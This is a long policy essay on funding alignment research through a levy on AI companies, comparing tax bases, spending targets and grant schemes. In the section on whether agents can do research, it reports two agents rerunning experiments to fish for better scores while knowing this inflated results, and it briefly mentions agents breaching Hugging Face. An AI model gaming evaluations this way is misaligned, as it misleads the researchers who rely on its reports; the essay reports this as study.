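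Whether the free chatbot counts depends on the wording. PRIA says the calculation covers all tokens processed, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to tokens that companies sell. Free tokens have no invoice, so officials would have to estimate their market value, presumably from the provider's price list. Casar says the second measure is meant to stop companies from "gaming the system", in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

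All the proceeds would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* also lists scientific research, so an alignment institute might conceivably win a grant, but only as an employer.

The link to unemployment suits a jobs programme. One academic supporter points out in the sponsors' announcement that if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue", and the government would then need less money for new jobs. The need for alignment research doesn't depend on unemployment, because a model could become much more dangerous while everyone still had work. An alignment fee that copied this bill should therefore leave out the sliding rate.

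### What counts as revenue

Revenue can be defined in more than one way. In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. The difference arose because the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. At 3%, the company would owe $2.1 billion on the higher figure and $1.5 billion on the lower. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so two companies with identical businesses could receive different bills unless the statute imposed one method. If the law counted the full sale for both the developer and the partner, it would tax the same money twice.

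Bundling also makes AI revenue hard to measure. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 subscription and raises the price to $35, the AI revenue might be $5, a share of the $35, or nothing if the company drops the cheaper version. A company could also lower its revenue by selling cheaply to its own subsidiary, so H.R. 10044 counts certain transactions between related companies.

A good reason to base the levy on revenue rather than a new unit is that tax offices already deal with comparable problems in ordinary sales taxes. Taxing profits would raise little from the companies closest to the risk. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The levy would fund research that should be done before more dangerous models are built, so it cannot depend on these companies becoming profitable.

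Patel and Gordon, whom Leddy also quotes, expect a specific tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope", partly because it may not raise enough to address the national debt. An alignment fee needs to raise much less, because a research programme costs a tiny fraction of what the US government borrows. A low rate on a growing industry could be enough.

### Checking the token count

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed technical case for a token tax. They want it to replace tax revenue that governments would lose as AI displaced workers, and to give countries without AI companies a share of the proceeds. AI providers would pay the government a percentage of what they charge customers. Smaller AI companies would be exempt, and so would sales to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. There is less reason to exempt business sales from an alignment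 fee, because an AI agent with access to a company's accounts can do at least as much damage as one that plans a holiday.

Under their scheme, cloud companies, which own the machines that run the models, would check developers' token counts in up to three stages:

1. *Black-box audit.* The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own usage records, without looking inside the model.
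2. *Norm-based tax.* If the cloud company cannot verify the count, the developer pays according to the average number of tokens that its type of model uses per request. Different languages have different norms. Norway has used a similar method to stop tax evasion.
3. *White-box audit.* If the norm also fails, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generates its output, so that they can confirm the count directly.

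Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two stages are unsolved research problems. For now, the scheme would depend on the white-box audit, which is the hardest to write into law because it exposes companies' intellectual property. A dishonest developer can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways. It can also secretly replace an expensive model with a cheap one, or run up reasoning tokens that neither the user nor the auditor sees. A norm avoids the counting problem, but officials still need to know which model ran. The paper suggests research into digital watermarks and secure hardware.

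Most of this difficulty disappears if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because a tax office can then check the developer's invoices against what customers paid without knowing how many tokens they bought. Token counts still matter for a fixed charge, and for services without an itemised price, such as free chatbots and flat monthly subscriptions. For those, a norm is probably the most practical of the three stages, because a rough average is accurate enough for a levy of 1% or 2%.

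The choice of auditor is also awkward because Google both develops models and rents out computing capacity, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a combined company, but that would not make the check independent.

### Charging for computing capacity

Faivre and Cen suggest charging the levy close to the customer when harm grows with use, and further up the supply chain when production itself is dangerous. Alignment involves both kinds of risk. An error-prone customer-service model does more damage the more people use it, while a model capable of escaping its developer's control may be dangerous before anyone buys it.

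#### Training compute

For the second kind of danger, training compute is the best available base. The EU's AI Act and an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 both use it as a proxy for a model's capability and risk. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. At a rate of five cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer would owe $50 million for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and $50,000 for one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The data tax proposed in 2023 would have worked in almost the same way, since by a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token.

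Irwin and colleagues think that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, since cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is used to train or run a model. Measuring compute precisely matters less for a levy than for a rule that reserves a minimum share of compute for safety, because a company that hid 6% of its compute from a levy would avoid only 6% of the bill.

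However, the levy's income would be irregular. If ten large runs a year supply most of the money and three developers postpone theirs until January, the research fund loses almost a third of its income for the year. As with the data tax, developers would also pay less for an equally dangerous model as methods improve, unless officials keep raising the rate. Irwin and colleagues make a similar objection to FLOP taxes on use: if a provider halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens of output, its tax on that output falls by half, although the output replaces just as much human work.

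A levy on all training would also penalise some useful work. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might use models off the shelf instead of adapting them to their own purposes. Developers also use training to make models safer, but exempting safety training would give them a reason to relabel other training as safety work. Exempting every run below a high threshold would protect most small users, but it would tempt some developers to keep their runs just under the threshold.

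#### Electricity

A great advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports projected revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity a year. The money could go to public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and cleaning up hazardous waste.

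Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania who says he is not an economist, suggests a much smaller charge of a few dollars per megawatt-hour, or about half a cent per GPU-hour (one AI chip running for an hour). It would apply only to sites with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. The two figures are equivalent if a chip and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts and the charge is about $3.50 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a site that drew one gigawatt all year would pay about $31 million. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, half a cent is 0.2% of the price.

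Valenti's charge would start a fund that would eventually pay everyone an equal dividend, though he expects it to collect only a few billion dollars and pay no dividends in its first decade. The larger payments would come from a separate agreement by companies to share their profits above about $275 billion a year. The half-cent charge would be a modest but dependable source of research money.

An electricity meter doesn't measure an AI model's use separately from that of a video service in the same building. Electricity use is also a poor measure of risk, because a more efficient chip performs more computation for the same levy. Taxing electricity makes more sense for Salinas's purposes, since a data centre's demands on the grid and the surrounding area grow with its consumption.

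Advocates in Australia have urged a 5% levy on data centres. How much such a levy raises depends on what the law applies it to. For a site that costs $4 billion to build and equip, takes in $1 billion a year and spends $50 million a year on electricity, a 5% levy could be $200 million once on the capital cost, $50 million a year on receipts or $2.5 million a year on electricity spending. US Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on operators of American data centres is based on receipts, and he wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects.

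#### Chips

A chip levy would have few collection points, because a small number of companies sell most AI chips and customs officers see the imports. It would also reach companies that run models privately. Over time, it can cost chip owners about the same as a charge on use. A chip that runs continuously for five years works for 43,800 hours, so a charge of half a cent an hour would cost its owner $219. If the chip costs $30,000, a purchase tax of about 0.7% raises the same amount, but all of it in the first year. A fund that relied on chip sales would therefore receive a lot of money during a building boom and very little afterwards, while the chips were still running.

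Economists also object that a compute tax can discourage investment. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, separates a tax on the stock of chips and data centres from a tax on the flow of their use, and warns anyone who cares about economic output to stay away from compute taxes. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, distinguishes productive investment from the services that consumers buy. If a tax makes chips more expensive, companies build less computing capacity, and the output from that capacity is lost too. The effect is probably small at 0.7%, but it would not be at 20%.

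#### Training data

Training data is the weakest of the technical bases. Developers rarely disclose what they use, and they can filter it, repeat it or generate more with another model. Faivre and Cen mention a tax on the number of non-synthetic training samples in a discussion of how to help writers and artists. Such a tax would encourage developers to use more synthetic data, which is no safer. Even a tax credit for paying creators needs careful wording. If the credit depends on the amount paid, developers will sign a few large licensing deals, and if it depends on the number of people paid, they will make many tiny payments. The proceeds might reasonably go to creators, but the amount of human writing in a model's training data is a poor indication of how much alignment work the model needs.

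### Foreign hosting and privately run models

Suppose a British customer pays $100 to an American company that runs its model in Norway. A British tax on electricity or chips collects nothing, while a 3% levy on AI sales to British customers collects $3. An American tax on electricity or chips could also miss models run abroad. Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who warn that ending tax breaks for American data centres may drive investment overseas.

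In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, when foreigners own the AI, most of the lasting gain leaves the country as a licence fee. Corporate, robot, compute and token taxes largely miss this fee, but a tax on revenue earned in the country, or on the payment as it crosses the border, reaches it. The model's assumptions change the size of the effect but not the importance of location. Irwin and colleagues are more hopeful about token taxes because theirs depends on where the customer is. A tax on tokens produced by domestic servers would have the weakness Wossnig describes.

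Charging by the customer's location risks trade retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they introduced taxes on digital services, and they expect similar pressure against a token tax. They propose that a group of countries act together, since a market the size of the EU is harder to punish or abandon. Smaller countries acting alone would take a real risk to fund a modest research budget.

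Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a company that runs one on its own chips doesn't buy AI from a provider, so there is no invoice to tax. H.R. 10044 would charge the company that deploys such a model, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. That would be hard to prove against an employer that simply stopped hiring. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can report how its owners use it. Both would take years to set up and raise questions about surveillance, for a fairly small gain in revenue.

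Valenti's electricity charge applies to both open and closed models, provided the site is large enough. A threshold of 25 megawatts corresponds to roughly 18,000 to 25,000 chips, so a firm running 1,000 chips on its own premises would pay nothing. This may be tolerable for an alignment fee. Few companies would run their own model to save 2%, and those that did would usually be using a model that someone else had trained. The incentive for companies to run their own model would be much stronger under Weinberg's 10% surcharge.

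### Who should collect it

The national tax authority should normally collect the levy directly from AI companies above a revenue threshold. It would then handle a few dozen returns instead of many thousands from shops, and Faivre and Cen note that tax authorities already hold records on many AI firms that they can use to check the returns. Utilities could collect an electricity charge just as cheaply. A city could collect a fee through its grocers, but it would have little power to audit a model developer in another state or country.

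Of the seven bases, a percentage of AI revenue from customers in the country suits an alignment fee best. Its main fault is that a developer with a dangerous model but no sales would pay nothing. Under H.R. 10044, a company pays the higher of two amounts, and the same structure with a different second measure could correct this fault. Suppose the levy is 1% of AI revenue or 1% of spending on compute, whichever is greater. A developer with $5 billion in revenue that spends $20 billion on compute would owe $200 million instead of $50 million. If its revenue later reached $50 billion and its compute spending $30 billion, it would owe $500 million, based on its revenue. The compute measure should cover chips and data centres that a developer owns as well as those it rents. Otherwise developers could avoid it by building their own, which the largest companies can most easily afford to do.

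## Setting the amount and spending it on alignment research

Lawmakers could set the rate of an alignment fee by estimating what alignment research is worth to society, or by estimating how much money researchers could use well. For the United States alone, the first method gives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The second gives a few hundred million to begin with.

### What the research might be worth

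In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, Jones estimates that this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, provided the money reduces the risk. For comparison, Covid-19 had a death rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit it, though Jones doubts that 4% was exactly the right amount.

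The March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets out the full model. A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After about ten years, either AI causes human extinction or the danger passes. The person chooses x to get the largest value of:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life after the danger passes, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending should rise until the last dollar reduces the risk by just enough to be worth a dollar of lost consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, this happens when:

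s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously sets effectiveness at 0.01, the risk at 1% and the value of a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

The detailed version gives a much higher answer. Its baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes 1 − 0.5^1.58, or about two thirds, of the removable risk. A risk of 0.67% remains. Jones then changes one input at a time:

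| Input | Baseline | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5%: spend 8.3% of GDP | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |
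| Years until the danger | 10 | 5: spend 16.9% | 20: spend 10.2% |

The size of the risk and the removable share change the answer most, by 14.9 percentage points each. In the third row, both changes reduce spending, because ineffective research is a poor investment and very effective research needs less money. All these figures exclude people not yet born. Counting one future generation the same size as the present one raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

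The gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes mostly from effectiveness, which is 0.01 in the rough calculation and 0.275 in the detailed baseline. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of alignment research changes the chance of extinction, so both effectiveness values are guesses. Jones's figure for the risk is also a guess, but a fairly low one. The draft cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

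To allow for so much uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. In fewer than 2% of the runs, it was above zero but below 1% of GDP, which is the range any likely alignment fee would raise. But in the model, the first dollars reduce the risk most, so if any spending is worthwhile, a fee far below the best amount is too.

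Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares risky AI with a future in which a good outcome is certain but permanently costs a fixed share of annual consumption. In their model, society would pay at least 10% of consumption for that certainty, even if the odds of disaster were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate. But that payment buys complete safety, which no research fund can promise.

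Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that 1% of US GDP came to more than $310 billion by January 2026. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Neither model specifies what the money buys, so the $310 billion should not be read as a research budget. The 4% that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mainly lost business, and an equivalent sum for AI could likewise include the cost of developing it more slowly.

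### What alignment research receives now

In 2024, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a target based on companies' budgets instead. They called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would be at least $5 billion for a developer with a $15 billion budget. The call had no legal force and left companies to decide what counted as safety, but a target set as a share of research spending grows with the industry.

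Estimates of actual spending differ widely, partly because they compare it with different things. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* puts worldwide funding for AI safety at less than 1% of the equity the leading AI companies raise in a year, and one five-hundredth of the cost of building data centres for the most advanced AI. *Safety Research & Resources* gives a spending ratio of 1 to 10,000. Both figures cover AI safety in general, not just alignment.

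A headcount is more useful for setting a budget. *Safety Research & Resources* counts about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, at 68 organisations, and another 500 people working on governance and policy. If we assume each technical researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total is $240 million a year. The count covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety, so it would leave out a statistician who studies the same problems in an ordinary university department.

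Spending inside the big companies is the largest unknown. A developer with a $20 billion annual compute budget that used 4% of it for safety research would spend $800 million, more than three times the rough total of $240 million. No company publishes audited figures for this spending, so the total could be several times higher than any estimate based on specialist organisations.

Philanthropic funding is also growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution, a non-profit research group, six weeks after their first conversation (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That forecast covers every cause and depends on both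 Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1% of the money went to alignment, that would be $400 million a year.

Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen also suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI shares would shrink their giving just when companies were cutting their own research. A levy on revenue would also raise less in a crash, but the drop would usually be smaller, because customers keep paying for a useful product even when its maker's share price falls.

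### What a 1% levy would raise

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, according to its securities filing. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. A 1% levy on their combined $118 billion would raise about $1.18 billion a year.

This is about five times the roughly $240 million for specialist organisations and more than seven times Resolution's entire grant, but only 0.004% of US GDP. Such a levy could not raise Jones's $310 billion, whatever its rate, because that exceeds the two companies' combined revenue.

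The calculation uses worldwide revenue, while a national levy would probably cover only sales to customers in that country. If half the sales were to American customers, a 1% American levy would raise $590 million from these two companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and other sellers of AI would add to that. The total would also depend on how the law treats sales through partners.

A fee on groceries could raise the same amount at a much lower rate. Americans spend very roughly $1 trillion a year on groceries, so the fee would be about 0.12%, or 12 cents on a $100 purchase. The workshop's receipt could have shown a realistic alignment fee that few shoppers would have noticed.

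AI revenue is more volatile than grocery sales. Chen asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one respondent relayed a chatbot's estimate of 10%. If revenue fell by 80%, the 1% levy would raise $236 million. The fund should save some of what it collects in good years so that it can keep paying researchers on three-year contracts.

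### Deciding which work qualifies

A fund of this size would attract applications for almost anything that makes a model better, so it needs a definition of alignment research. It could use the one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines the field as work on making AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with humans still able to supervise and control it. The scheme's reviewers also judge each application's relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team.

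Companies draw the boundaries differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites work on making open-weight models safer to release, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk. One suggested project would make models better at defending computers but not much better at attacking them. That would be valuable, but it mainly addresses what malicious users might do with an obedient model. A statute would have to mention misuse explicitly for the fee to fund such work.

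Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. An engineer might use the same tool to find out why a model deceives its users and why a coding assistant keeps choosing the wrong file. The fund could reasonably pay to develop the tool and test it on models that outsiders can inspect, while the company pays to use it on the coding assistant.

Even research that clearly qualifies may be a poor use of the money. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), Buck argues that the detailed study of models' internal mechanisms was probably bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. That is one researcher's judgement, but it shows why a list of approved subjects cannot replace reviewers who compare projects.

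Content filters, which block dangerous requests or answers, satisfy the part of the British definition about harmful side effects. But a filter can work perfectly without making the model behind it any safer, and companies need filters anyway to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. Running a filter should therefore not qualify, though a public test of how often different companies' filters fail could, if the fund covers misuse.

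Security fits the definition too, because a stolen model is no longer under its developer's oversight. But then a company could charge the fund for door locks and staff vetting. A narrower rule would cover research on containing a model that tries to evade its controls, and exclude protection against ordinary thieves.

One of the Alignment Project's grants shows how hard it is to separate alignment from product improvement. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With their method, the outcome of training follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer a model towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance, which are gains any AI company would pay for. For a project like this, the fund could withhold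 part of the grant until the researchers begin the work on steering.

A good general rule would be to fund work whose main result helps people outside the applicant's company judge or correct how a model behaves. Under this rule, the fund would pay for the interpretability tool and the public filter test but not the coding assistant or the door locks, though reviewers would still disagree about the optimiser.

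### Grants, contracts, prizes and chips

#### Open grants

The Alignment Project is the closest existing model for an alignment fund. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since reached £27 million. The money comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropies, and from companies including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the sum as $7.5 million and argues that no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe.

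The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of all applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. Besides the optimiser project, the Institute is funding economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language, so that people can follow the reasoning.

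The Institute has described what these projects will attempt but has not announced findings from them, so the scheme has shown only that it can attract and select proposals. The announcement said the next round would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A levy could fix this lack of continuity, since the Institute could plan several rounds without first persuading about 16 donors to contribute again.

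Open grants are good at finding ideas officials would not have thought of, but they usually favor cautious projects. Braun complains that AI safety jobs and funding reward unambitious research, and praises people who took on hard problems and have not succeeded. A levy-funded body could reserve perhaps a fifth of its budget for projects reviewers consider unlikely to succeed but very valuable if they do.

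#### Contracts for set problems

A fund can also choose the problem itself and hire teams to solve it. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists specialists in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and the integration of AI into society. Such different groups probably wouldn't propose a joint project in an open competition. A contract also lets the fund stop paying when a team misses its targets. But the fund has to pick the right problem, and researchers disagree about what alignment is.

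Contracts suit urgent work particularly well. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate after its agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan reports that one of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's investigators were available because a donor had already paid to build it up. A levy-funded body could keep several such teams on retainer so that they did not depend on the company under investigation for money.

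#### Prizes

Apart from the cost of judging, a funder pays for a prize only when someone succeeds. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offered $250,000 for benchmarks that measure or reduce AI risks, split into three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to its *CAIS Field Building* page. Benchmarks are a sensible subject for prizes because judges can run them and compare the results, whereas nobody could judge an entry that claimed to have aligned a superintelligence. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid, so they work better as a supplement to grants than as a replacement.

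#### Compute in kind

Many academics need chips more than they need salaries, so the Center for AI Safety lends researchers a cluster of processors for free. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation describes ten servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, or 80 chips, while its *Compute Cluster* page gives 256. The two figures may come from different dates. Running continuously, 80 chips provide about 700,000 chip-hours a year. Renting them at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $1.75 million, or about 0.15% of what a 1% levy would raise.

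The Center for AI Safety has to ration even this small service. Its *New Project Approval Form* page limits each job to 48 hours, with exceptions on request, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. Trainees can use only part of the cluster. An undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, is closed to new applicants and describes the scheme as primarily for professors because capacity is limited. These rules divide the chips fairly among many small projects, but they make it difficult to study the large models that cause most concern.

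Companies can give compute too. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price and encourage researchers to build their work around its product. If a fund let companies pay the levy in credits, a company whose costs were 40% of its list price could settle a $50,000 bill for $20,000. The fund would do better to collect cash and let researchers choose where to spend it.

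### How fast researchers could use the money

The levy's $1.18 billion would come to almost $2 million for each of the 600 technical researchers counted in 2025. At $400,000 per researcher, it would support 2,950 people. *Safety Research & Resources* puts the field's growth at 21% a year, and at that rate the field would take more than eight years to reach that size. If computing raised the cost to $1 million per researcher, the levy would support 1,180 people, and the field would reach that size in about three and a half years.

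The Alignment Project's applications are another measure of demand. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the average grant would have cost about £45 million, or $61 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's donation. Funding all 800 applications, including the weakest, would have cost roughly $480 million. More money would attract more proposals, and a cap of £1 million per grant rules out large ones. Still, a new fund that tried to give away $1.18 billion in its first year would probably have to fund a lot of weak work.

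More people want to do this research than there are jobs for them. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term positions in AI safety. Experienced supervisors are probably scarcer than applicants, and they take years to train. If the fund only raised salaries, organisations would hire each other's senior staff and total research would hardly change.

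Resolution's $160 million grant has a good mechanism for this problem. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much compute it needs. A public fund could attach the same conditions to its larger grants. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities, though it does not match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff.

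#### Whether AI agents can do the research

If AI systems could do alignment research, the shortage of people would matter much less, because a fund could spend its money on chips. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent a new training method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to beat a strong existing method and match the gains from a recent human invention that they had never seen.

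On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, so Owen and Bye credited it with 15% after adjusting for time. The model also seemed to have copied earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their records showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models failed to fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

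For an alignment fund, the misleading reports are worse than the low scores. A human expert has to check each result, so cheap agents would increase demand for experts, who are scarce. Alignment research also has fewer clear measures of success than the training task in Epoch's test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that agents can now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much AI research it isn't.

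These results may soon be out of date. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of their group's everyday tasks, and the best two averaged 65% in October.

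Resolution is betting that theory will be the exception. It argues that leading models can now make real progress on theoretical questions, and that theorists have more ways to check whether an answer is right than experimenters trying to raise a score. If so, a fund should spend its agent budget on theoretical problems first, because checking the answers takes less of an expert's time.

A cautious legislature could start the levy at 0.25%. On worldwide sales of $118 billion, that would raise $295 million, enough to more than double the rough total for specialist organisations. The legislature could increase the rate towards 1% as the number of capable researchers grew, or sooner if AI agents became trustworthy enough to do much of the research.

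### Signs that the fund is failing

The most predictable failure is that companies would relabel product work as alignment research. If a company applied for $20 million to study "reliable instruction following", the fund could ask which results a competitor could use. One warning sign would be a series of grants whose findings appear in the company's next product but not in any publication. Another would be a company reporting that its alignment staff doubled in the year the fee began, while its other engineering teams shrank by the same number of people.

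Grant money may also flow back to the companies that paid the levy. Resolution plans to spend part of its money on tokens and GPUs, as any serious alignment group would, and much of that spending will go to AI and cloud companies. If the fund's grantees spent 40% of $1.18 billion with the companies that paid the levy, those companies would get $472 million back as sales. The research would still get done, but the levy would cost the companies less than its headline rate implies. The fund should publish how much each company paid, won in grants and sold to grantees. An independent board would find it easier to refuse a company that had paid in a lot and expected some of it back.

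Unspent money is a more ambiguous sign. A fund that promises a university £1 million over three years will still hold most of it after the first year, and a reserve against a crash is prudent. A better measure is the balance that the fund has neither promised to anyone nor put in that reserve. If it collected $1.18 billion a year and found good uses for only $300 million a year, it would have more than $2.6 billion to spare after three years. It should then cut the rate, because reviewers under pressure to spend the money would start approving projects they had previously turned down.

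## Deciding whether people have a right to compute

An alignment fund can turn applicants away without wronging them, because nobody has a right to a research grant. That may not be true of an access fund. If people have a right to compute, someone the fund turned away could go to court, and a government that ran short of money could not simply close the fund. If they have no such right, the government may open, shrink or close the fund as it sees fit, as a council may with a public swimming pool.

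People could sue the fund for compute only if they had a claim right to it. American "right to compute" laws and bills create liberty rights, which only stop the government from interfering.

### Montana's liberty right

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how state, county and city governments may restrict people from owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The definition covers hardware, software, algorithms, networks and even analog tools. The legislature derived the right from the Montana constitution's protections for property and free expression. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

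The Act requires any restriction to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", with no milder way to achieve the same thing. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech, and few laws survive it. If a county were worried about noise from data centres, a ban on all of them would probably fail the test, because a noise limit would solve the problem. The noise limit would probably pass, since the Act lists nuisances from data centres among its examples of a compelling interest. The other examples are fraud and deception, knowingly distributed harmful deepfakes, and risk management for critical infrastructure.

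The Act also creates one duty, requiring any organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut the system down.

The main section of the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), in a chapter on state actions affecting private property, is awkwardly worded. It applies to a restriction on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this to mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that a challenger must first prove infringement. On the second reading, the Act adds little to the constitution. The word "lawful" is also a problem, because the legislature decides what is lawful. If it banned the training of very large models, a prosecutor could argue that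 nobody could train one for a lawful purpose. A court would probably still test the ban against the Act, since the right would otherwise protect very little.

A state that wanted its own alignment fee would have to consider whether the fee restricts computing. A 0.7% tax on chips hardly does, but a tax of 200 times the cost of a training run, like the one the hackathon team proposed in 2023, plainly would. The Montana Act does not override federal law, so it would not block a national levy.

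### The bills that followed

Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, as Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports. Other states have found the law harder to copy than that headline suggests.

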